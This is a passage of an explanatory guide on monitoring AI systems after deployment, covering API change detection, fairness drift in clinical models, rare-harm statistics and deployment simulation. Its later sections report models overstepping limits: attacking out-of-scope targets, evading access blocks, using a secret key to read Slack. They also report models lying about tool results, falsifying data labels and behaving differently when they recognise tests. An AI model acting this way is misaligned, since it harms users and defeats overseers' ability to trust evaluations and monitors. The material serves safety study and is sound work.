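1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" repeatedly, and each time request a single token along with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the likeliest tokens.
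2. Average each token's log probability over an earlier period and a later one.
3. Take the average absolute difference between the two periods.
4. Shuffle the responses between the periods many times and recalculate. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the system has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tried this method on five small models and 290 altered versions of them, some with only one step of extra training. They compared it with two other methods. The AUC in the table measures how well each method distinguishes the altered versions from the originals.

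| Method | Probes | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | One prompt, one token of output | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on fixed questions | 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares whole answers | 25 prompts, up to 50 tokens each | 0.67 | $146 |

The saving is clear, but the lead over fixed questions is within the margin of error. Model Equality Testing would probably be better at detecting a completely different model than these tiny alterations.

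The researchers then monitored 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. None of the 19 OpenAI services showed a change. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. Without confirmation, it is unclear how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the method missed. To limit false alarms, the method counted only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average.

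Many providers don't reveal token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, only 23% of the services that responded revealed them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) detects changes without them by using "border inputs", prompts for which the model's top tokens are nearly tied. On these prompts, a small change to the model can visibly alter how often each token appears. The method costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that uses only output text.

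Providers can also cheat by recognizing the probes and sending them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test for open-weight models that reduces this risk. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model and checks where the provider's answers rank among the copy's answers. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common. The test works with ordinary questions, so the provider can't easily pick out the probes.

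Outside checks are much better at finding a lasting replacement than an occasional fault. When 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, an hourly probe would have been misrouted about once every five days, and the daily average would hardly have changed. A detected change may also be harmless. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the software divided text into tokens. Chauvin and colleagues therefore suggest using the cheap probe to decide when to run a fuller test. The pharmacy would rerun its 500 fixed questions whenever the probe detected a change, and save the new probabilities as the baseline if the answers were as good as before.

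## Does the system still treat groups of people alike?

The sepsis score flags 80% of the hospital's sepsis cases overall, but it could still miss a large share of the cases in one group. Suppose 600 of the month's 1,000 patients are men and 400 are women, and sepsis is equally common in both groups.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged | 17.5% (105 of 600) | 16.25% (65 of 400) | 1.25 points |
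| True positive rate | 85% (51 of 60) | 72.5% (29 of 40) | 12.5 points |
| False positive rate | 10% (54 of 540) | 10% (36 of 360) | 0 |
| Average estimated risk | 10% | 8% | 2 points |
| Actual sepsis rate | 10% | 10% | 0 |

Demographic parity means that the system flags the same share of each group, and the shares here are nearly equal. Equalized odds means that both groups have the same true positive and false positive rates. *KAISEN* measures the departure from equalized odds as the larger of the differences in these two rates, which is 12.5 points here. Calibration within groups means that estimated risks match actual rates in each group. The score is accurate for men on average but understates women's risk by 2 points. When an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a useful model generally can't satisfy all three definitions.

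Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, attach a date to such measures. For demographic parity, the gap at time *t* is:

gapₜ = Pₜ(flagged | man) − Pₜ(flagged | woman)

The gap can change over time because the patients have changed or because the model has. If sepsis becomes half as common among men, an unchanged model flags only 13.75% of them. The demographic parity gap goes from 1.25 points to −2.5, while the equalized odds gap stays at 12.5. A team therefore has to choose its measure based on the harm it wants to prevent. For sepsis alerts, *KAISEN* recommends comparing the share of cases missed at a fixed alarm rate, because late treatment can kill.

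Even the right measure of a gap doesn't show its cause. If the women are older on average and the score misses sepsis more often in older patients of both sexes, the gap comes from how the score handles age. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) suggests using weighted estimates to separate such causes. The hospital could weight the men's cases to match the women's ages and compare again. If the gap disappears, the score is still missing women with sepsis, but the repair should start with how it handles age.

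### Ten years of surgery at veterans' hospitals

Davis and colleagues followed gaps like these for ten years, using 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They used the 172,345 operations from 2013 to train and first test three models that predicted death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then scored the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, by sex and by race. Race was not an input. Men accounted for 91% of the operations, and the comparison by race covered only Black and White patients because the other groups were too small.

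Each model ran in two versions, one of which stayed as it was in 2013. For the other, a drift detector tracked calibration across all patients, and its alarms could trigger a recalibration, which adjusts the estimated risks without retraining the model. Over the decade, the mortality model was recalibrated twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

At the start, women were ahead on one measure and behind on another.

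| Women minus men, 2013 | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +12.5 points | +9.6 points | +9.0 points |
| True positive rate | +8.6 points (not significant) | −13.8 points | −17.9 points |

Women had fewer complications, so fewer of them would pass a risk threshold shared with men. The model would therefore raise fewer false alarms for women and, since most patients have no complication, be more accurate for them, but it would also miss more of the women who do have complications. The gaps by race were smaller. Accuracy was 2.0 points higher for Black patients than for White patients in the mortality model, 1.3 points higher in the pneumonia model and about equal in the readmission model.

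Several of these gaps then drifted. The article reports the direction and statistical significance of each drift but shows its size only in charts. With about 40,000 operations per quarter, even a small, steady drift could be statistically significant.

| Gap | Original model | Recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by sex, readmission | Grew | Returned to near its 2013 size |
| Accuracy by sex, death | Grew | Grew less |
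| Accuracy by sex, pneumonia | Grew | Grew about as much |
| Accuracy by race, pneumonia | Grew, as accuracy fell faster for Black patients | Still grew, though both groups did better |
| Calibration by sex, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stayed level, and was wider than the original model's in later years |

The last row shows why tracking only the gap between groups can mislead. The original pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and stayed the same for women, so the gap narrowed although neither group was better off. Recalibration helped men more than women, which kept the gap open.

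Recalibration had such mixed effects because it applied one correction to everyone. Suppose a model comes to overstate men's risk by 2 points while its estimates for women stay right. If men make up 91% of the cases, the best single correction lowers every estimate by about 1.8 points, which leaves men's estimates nearly right but women's about 1.8 points too low. If the estimates had drifted equally for both sexes, the same method would have repaired both. Davis and colleagues also think the number of men probably explains the pneumonia result. They call the study exploratory and tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than any single row.

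### Small groups

The 17.9-point gap in the true positive rate for pneumonia had a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 34.4 points. The 2013 test set contained only about 2,600 operations on women, and probably fewer than 60 of these led to pneumonia.

A true positive rate depends only on people who have the outcome. Of 10,000 decisions, a group with 10% of the cases supplies 1,000, and at a 5% outcome rate only 50 of those are positives. If the score flags 80% of them, the standard error is:

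√(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 5.7 percentage points

The true rate could plausibly be from 69% to 91%. The other 9,000 decisions include 450 positives, which give a rate with a standard error of 1.9 points, so the gap between the two rates has a standard error of 6.0 points. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the smallest gap the hospital can reliably detect is 2.8 times that standard error, or about 17 points.

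An audit that lists only statistically significant gaps tends to list the larger groups. In *KAISEN*'s synthetic patient data, the number of diseases in which a gap reached significance had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap. The correlation rose to 0.78 when the researchers divided each gap by the smallest gap the audit could detect.

Pooling decisions over time makes smaller gaps detectable. If the 10,000 decisions are one month's worth, a full year gives 600 positives from the small group and lowers the smallest detectable gap to about 5 points. But pooling can hide recent changes. If the group's true positive rate falls from 80% to 60% for the last three months of the year, the annual figure is still 75%. A hospital can report the pooled figure and run a CUSUM chart on the monthly ones.

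The pharmacy can also compare groups more precisely by choosing which answers to mark. Suppose 10% of its customers write in Spanish. A random sample of 200 answers would include about 20 in Spanish, and the difference in accuracy between the languages would have a standard error of 8.6 points. Marking 100 answers in each language lowers the standard error to 5.2 points without adding to the total. To estimate overall accuracy, the pharmacy then has to weight the accuracy in each language by that language's real share of all answers.

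Intersecting groups, such as older Black women, quickly become too small to measure reliably. If two characteristics each cover 10% of patients independently, only 1% have both, which leaves five positives in 10,000 decisions at a 5% outcome rate and a standard error of 18 points. Small groups can also dominate a summary that compares the best- and worst-treated groups. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested models on records of criminal defendants, including seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One model's equalized odds gap was 100 points, the largest possible, but excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced it to 29.6 points. Even a group of 30 would include only one or two positives at a 5% outcome rate, so a report should mark such groups as unmeasured, because readers would take "no significant gap" as evidence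 of equal treatment.

### Missing group data

Many systems don't record which group a person belongs to, or record it for only some people. In the Veterans Affairs study, about 5% of operations fall into none of the four race categories listed. Leaving such cases out is safe only if the model works as well for them as for the rest, and people with incomplete records may well differ.

A team could guess a person's group from their name. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) used language models to guess race and gender this way. Wrong guesses make the comparison between groups less accurate. If one label in five is wrong at random and the groups are equally large, a true gap of 12.5 points appears as 7.5. If a model also leaves a larger share of one group's names unclassified, the remaining names are no longer a representative sample.

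The law can also restrict the use of group data. The EU gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include race, religion and health. Amendments to the EU's AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) says the use must be "strictly necessary". The law firm DLA Piper adds that providers of high-risk systems may rely on the new rule only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. A provider that wants to compare error rates by ethnicity should therefore record why it needs the real data.

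### Paired prompts

Testers can often check a language model's fairness without using personal data, because they can write the group into the prompt themselves. In this kind of metamorphic test, they take a question where the group shouldn't matter, change only a name or another marker of the group, and compare the answers.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations. The models read descriptions of patients in pain, rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. The patients differed only in name or in stated race and sex, and the researchers compared each with a White man who had the same symptoms. They used several names per group because a single name might have its own associations. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, none of the 1,386 comparisons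 showed a significant difference.

The result is stronger for pain ratings than for treatment. On 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 comparisons ruled out a rating difference of more than a quarter of a point. The first part of the study, which tested four small models on six cases, couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points for opioids. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the configuration, 6% to 93% of responses gave the same White male patients the high opioid dose.

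Young and Matthews also measured how often answers change when the prompt stays identical, because answers vary between runs. But comparing that rate with how often answers change after a name swap can miss a real gap. Suppose a model recommends an opioid to 50% of one group and 55% of another. Two answers about the first group differ half the time, and so do two answers about patients from different groups. To find the 5-point gap, testers have to compare how often the model recommends the opioid to each group.

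A model that passes a fairness test using names can also fail one using dialect. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. Names and earlier conversations usually produced little or no average difference between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit statements often did. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, even the direction of the difference depended on the cue. The pharmacy's tests should therefore vary how customers write as well as their names.

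Some differences in how a system treats groups are harmless. For example, OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT more often wrote stories with female protagonists for users with female-sounding names. A person has to decide which differences count as harmful before anyone measures how often they occur.

### Audits that can stop early

An outside auditor may have to pay for every query, and so would like to stop as soon as the result is clear. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested a method for this:

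1. Set a tolerance for the gap, here 5 points.
2. Query the model on randomly chosen cases, one at a time.
3. After each answer, compare how well the data fit the best explanation with a gap above the tolerance and the best one with a gap within it.
4. Stop when one explanation fits much better, or after at most 4,000 queries.

They ran each audit 20 times on models that predict income, comparing women with men. These are four of the results when the auditor saw only the models' decisions.

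| Measure | True gap | Average queries | Right verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| Demographic parity | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| True positive rate | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |

The audit is quick when the gap is far above the tolerance, but often inconclusive when the gap is close to it. Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim an exact limit on the audit's error rate, and in another setting the audit wrongly rejected an acceptable model in two of 20 runs. They also assume the model doesn't change during the audit.

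*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on false alarms that holds even if the auditor chooses subgroups during the audit and stops at any time. The test assumes that every subgroup above a minimum size reaches a minimum score, say 80% correct answers. The auditor bets against this assumption, as in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, and rejects it once $1 has grown to $20, which again limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. If each wrong answer doubles the money and each right one cuts it by a quarter, nine wrong answers out of 20 are enough to reject it.

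This guarantee requires the auditor to sample at random from each chosen subgroup. It applies to a minimum score for every group, so a gap between two groups above the minimum doesn't count as a failure. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the auditor may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass certifies the whole system only if the auditor's search would eventually find any failing subgroup.

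Guarantees that allow constant checking are less precise than those for a single look. For a group whose rate never changes, Cano and colleagues' formulas give, at 95% confidence after 1,000 decisions, a margin of 4.3 points for a single look and 9.4 points for constant checking. If the rate can change in any way, a monitor can still report the past shares exactly, but no monitor can guarantee the long-run shares.

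A model update breaks the assumption that the system is fixed. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) have the owner declare a set of models it might switch to. From a sample of the current model's decisions, the auditor estimates the demographic parity gap and looks for models in the set that would preserve it. Ajarra and Basu prove that if the samples are independent and the declared set isn't too complex, a large enough sample keeps the error within a chosen margin with high probability. With 1,000 labelled cases, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 points on criminal records and 0.8 points on student records. A vendor that replaces the pharmacy's language model without notice has declared no such set, so the pharmacy has to repeat its own tests.

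### Adjusting the model for each group

One way to avoid the problem at the veterans' hospitals is to recalibrate the model separately for each group. In *KAISEN*'s synthetic data, this improved calibration but reduced the equalized odds gap in only 19 of 48 runs. Giving each group its own alert threshold reduced the gap in all 48. However, a hospital that uses separate thresholds has to know each patient's group when it makes the decision, and that data may be missing or restricted.

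Narla tried separate thresholds for each group on eight datasets, from seven independent sources, to achieve demographic parity. The adjustment narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset that started with a gap above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 that started below 5 points. The five failures among the large gaps disappeared when Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people or chose the thresholds on data that the model had not been trained on. The adjustment is therefore a poor choice for a model that is already nearly fair, although this conclusion rests on only four cases.

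A gap between groups can also narrow because the system treats everyone worse. On one set of loans, the adjustment nearly equalized predicted default rates across income groups by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every group, when only 20% defaulted. Part of the increase in predicted defaults may come from a change in how the method chose its thresholds.

Narla also tracked the adjusted models with a CUSUM monitor, under simulated drift that moved each gap 60% of the way back to its original size. Nine of the 21 combinations set off the alarm within two steps of launch, before any drift, because the adjustment had not brought their gaps below 10 points.

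## How often does the model cause harm, and can a test show it?

Safety testers may want to know whether anyone can make the model cause harm. They can find out with stress tests, which are sets of difficult or hostile prompts, and with red teaming, in which people or other models look for ways to make the model fail. To measure the prevalence of harm, or how often the model causes it in ordinary use, they need a random sample of what users send.

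The two kinds of test can give very different numbers for the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model's release, compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What the test counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a planted decoy during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Attempts to get around a warning or access block in office tasks | 64% | 19% |
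| Unintended outcomes, such as data leaks, in workplace tasks full of traps | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in ordinary coding tasks, replayed | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI designed the first three tests to provoke failures, while the last one replays tasks that its staff had given to coding agents. The rows count different kinds of misbehaviour, so task difficulty explains only part of the gap. The 64% is a very poor estimate of the rate in daily use, and the 0% does not prove that GPT-6 Astra never oversteps.

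A stress test measures only part of what determines prevalence:

harm rate = Σ (share of traffic of one kind) × (failure rate on that kind)

Suppose a customer asks for a lethal dose under a fictional pretext in 1 of every 10,000 conversations with the pharmacy's assistant, and the assistant gives it in 20% of those cases. That makes 2 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations. A stress test can estimate the 20%, but the 1 in 10,000 can only be measured from real traffic. The test also leaves out any kind of request that its designers didn't think of.

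The choice of prompts also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI explains that its older models refuse fewer of its fixed jailbreak prompts (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training) partly because the prompts were written to defeat older models. A new model's better score may therefore overstate its progress. Stress tests are still necessary for severe harms that are too rare to turn up in a sample.

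### Counting rare harms

The 3/*n* rule from the school bus tests applies here too. If a harm occurs at a true rate of 3/*n*, there is only about a 5% chance that *n* independent conversations will include no cases of it. A team that finds no harm in 100,000 conversations can therefore rule out only rates above about 3 per 100,000. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have about 300 harmful ones.

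Nobody can read 100,000 conversations, so an automated grader has to check most of them. Suppose the true rate of harmful conversations is 10 per 100,000, and the grader catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 99,890 | 99,891 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

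Only 8% of the flags are correct, and the raw count is 11 times the true count. The grader also makes changes hard to detect. If the true rate doubles, the number of flags rises only from 109 to 118, which is within normal chance variation. Detecting the doubling would take about 240,000 conversations in each period with a perfect grader, and about 2.2 million with this one.

A team that knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

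true rate = (share flagged − false flag rate)/(share of harms caught − false flag rate)

Here the formula gives (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 10 per 100,000. But if the team believes the false flag rate is 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the formula gives 21 per 100,000. Measuring the false flag rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 400,000 harmless answers that people have checked.

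Having a person read the 109 flagged conversations and count the 9 real cases takes much less work. The reader won't see the harm that the grader missed, so the team also has to test the grader on known harmful examples. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did both for a monitor for cheating by models. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false flags and ran it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand. AISI still treats the resulting counts of cheating as lower bounds.

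A team can also check more answers from the kinds of conversation where harm is likely. In the earlier example, 3 in 10,000 of the pharmacy assistant's answers recommended a dangerous dose, and a team checking 200 random answers a week found one only about every four months. Suppose all of these errors occur in the 2% of conversations about sedatives and strong painkillers. The error rate in that group is then 1.5%, so checking 200 of its answers a week would find about three errors. Multiplying 1.5% by the group's 2% share of traffic gives the overall rate of 3 in 10,000. The team still needs some random checks of other conversations, in case the assistant also recommends wrong doses of other medicines, such as children's cough syrup.

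### Replaying past conversations

These methods measure harm that has already reached users. In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to estimate prevalence before release, which it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
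2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Prepare a grader for each known kind of misbehaviour, including any that the audit found, and then freeze the graders. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that kind.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

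The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of model behavior. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate speech or encouraging a user's delusions, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

The simplest forecast is whether a category will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's forecasts with those from "challenging prompts", a stress test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI uses this test in its launch decisions, but it covers only nine of the 20 categories. Over three releases, rates in those nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions. The simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%), and the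 challenging prompts did so 7 times (54%).

That gap depends heavily on extremism, which accounts for three of the six misses by the challenging prompts. Every model had a failure rate of zero on those prompts, so the test couldn't predict a change in either direction. Having become too easy is a real weakness in a stress test, but without extremism the simulation was right on nine of ten changes and the challenging prompts on seven. Most of the 13 changes also come from releases that the researchers analysed in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, where they fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, the simulation was right on all four large changes and the challenging prompts on two.

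Forecasting the rate itself is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Here are six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Rate under GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
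| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Although the first two forecasts are impressive, over all 20 categories the simulation did no better than assuming that every rate would stay where it was under GPT-5.2. It was closer in 11 of the 20, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change does badly where the change was large. A team also can't know in advance which categories will change that much.

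The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March, before the release of GPT-5.4. After making the simulation more realistic, they registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts were not significantly better than either the previous period's rates or estimates based on the challenging prompts. The April forecasts were clearly better than the estimates based on the challenging prompts (p = 0.006), but the advantage became borderline (p = 0.047) after the researchers corrected a mistake that had made those estimates too weak.

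Even so, stress-test scores predict actual failure rates poorly. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the challenging prompts about non-violent crime, so a formula based on earlier models forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

### Where the errors came from

The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Using the previous period's rate as the forecast would have given a figure only about three times too low.

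Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the audit in step 3 works. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found afterwards that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before that release. Because calculator hacking was fairly common, it is weak evidence that the audit would catch a rarer or subtler behaviour.

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model for different things, or because the simulation's conditions differ from those of real use. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in conversations from its own deployment. Since these requests came from the model's real users, any remaining error, apart from chance, had to come from the simulated conditions.

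Most of the largest errors came from unrealistic test conditions. Under perfectly realistic conditions, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live service, which they have since corrected. This is encouraging because developers can fix their own software, even though they can't control what users will ask.

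The forecasts still depend on which conversations the researchers sample. In the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than it did from one model to the next, possibly because OpenAI changed the model's instructions during that time. The researchers sampled from a long period, but they now think the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

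### Can the model recognize a test?

Another advantage of a realistic simulation is that the model is less likely to recognize it as a test. Such recognition, called evaluation awareness, is fairly new. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker recalls first seeing it arise unprompted in Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier Anthropic model, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. The signs were much stronger in OpenAI's o3.

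Williams and colleagues measured the model's awareness of being tested in three ways. They gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and had it classify each as real use or a test. They also had a monitor search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, a test of whether it follows its developer's intentions. Another monitor looked for any reasoning about grading or oversight.

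| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming (covertly working against people's wishes) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of reward hacking (gaming the score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
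| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (school mathematics contest) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Across all the traditional tests, including two not in the table, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts correctly. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. The simulation scored about the same as real traffic, probably because the two consist of the same kind of conversation and differ only in who wrote the last reply.

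A model that recognizes a mathematics contest as a test is unlikely to answer differently. Recognition is more likely to affect tests of honesty or obedience, and OpenAI reports that it has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

A model may behave well during a test because it suspects that someone is watching, or recklessly because it thinks nothing around it is real. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges with instructions that didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 60 of 499 runs the model attacked targets outside the challenge. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The model often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this had affected the model's actions.

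A failure on a fixed safety suite shows that the model can do the harmful thing, and new failures after an update are a good reason to investigate. But a pass may show only how the model behaves when it recognizes a test. Adding more items of the same kind reduces random error but not this bias. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 2% of risky requests from people it takes for real users, and to none in tests it recognizes. It would show no failures on a suite of recognizable items, whether the suite had 500 items or 50,000.

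The system card for GPT-6 Astra includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In one test, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo similarly considered the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about the model's alignment either way, because testing lasted only three days and, across its tests, references to a possible test appeared in the model's reasoning in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one.

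### Replaying the work of agents

A chat is easy to replay because the new model needs only the text. A coding agent's task is harder to replay because the agent also reads files, runs commands and contacts other services, and the files and services may have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the developer is trying to predict.

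Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools instead. This model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. They tested the setup on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's staff by giving a judge model one real continuation and one simulated one. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

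OpenAI later used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks (last row of the first table). A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to attribute to chance if the flags are independent. "Serious" meant actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program.

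This simulation was less convincing than the ChatGPT one. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Some of that gap may come from differences between the models, because a mix of models produced the original traffic. But the judge also picked GPT-6 Astra's simulated work as real only 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. That makes the comparison more credible, though a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

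### Harms that a simulation can miss

A simulation can miss rare behaviour if its sample is too small. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including one.

Finding unknown kinds of misbehaviour takes even more data, because a single odd reply is easy to overlook. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, they could rule out only new kinds more common than about 3 per 100,000. For future versions, they suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, as in the pharmacy's check on sedatives. This would still miss harms that depend on a new tool if nothing in the old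 conversations prompts the model to use the tool harmfully.

Privacy rules also leave gaps in the data. The ChatGPT study covered only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, requests from other companies' software and any conversation with an attached file. People with something to hide may well prefer temporary chats, so harmful requests could be more common there than in the sample. Outside auditors can't see the private conversations and have to use public chat data, which is a weaker substitute.

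The forecasts also depend on graders that read the model's reasoning. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew the claim was untrue. In an AISI report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. Checking the forecasts after release might not expose this problem, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the measured rate. If a new model's reasoning no longer shows what it knows, both could be too low, and their close match would make the method look accurate.

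## Which of the five goals conflict?

Two goals can conflict for three reasons, and the reason determines what a team can do. Some conflicts are mathematical. No realistic model can meet both goals, so someone has to choose between them. Others come from current training methods and may shrink as those methods improve, so they are worth measuring again with each new model. The rest come from limited money, time or data. The pharmacy, for example, could check more Spanish answers and more answers about sedatives if it hired a second pharmacist.

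### Fairness measures that can't all hold

Suppose a model flags people in two groups, and the outcome is more common in one group than in the other. Write *p* for a group's outcome rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate, the share of true cases that the model misses. In a group of *n* people:

1. *np* people have the outcome, and the model flags *np*(1 − FNR) of them.
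2. A share PPV of all alerts is true, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alerts for every true one.
3. Dividing the number of false alerts by the *n*(1 − *p*) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula only rearranges the four cells of the sepsis table, so it applies to any yes-or-no decision. Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of alerts are true and the model misses 30% of cases. In a group with a 50% outcome rate, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 47%. In a group with a 30% outcome rate, it is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 20%. Retraining the model cannot close that gap while the 60% and 30% figures hold for both groups.

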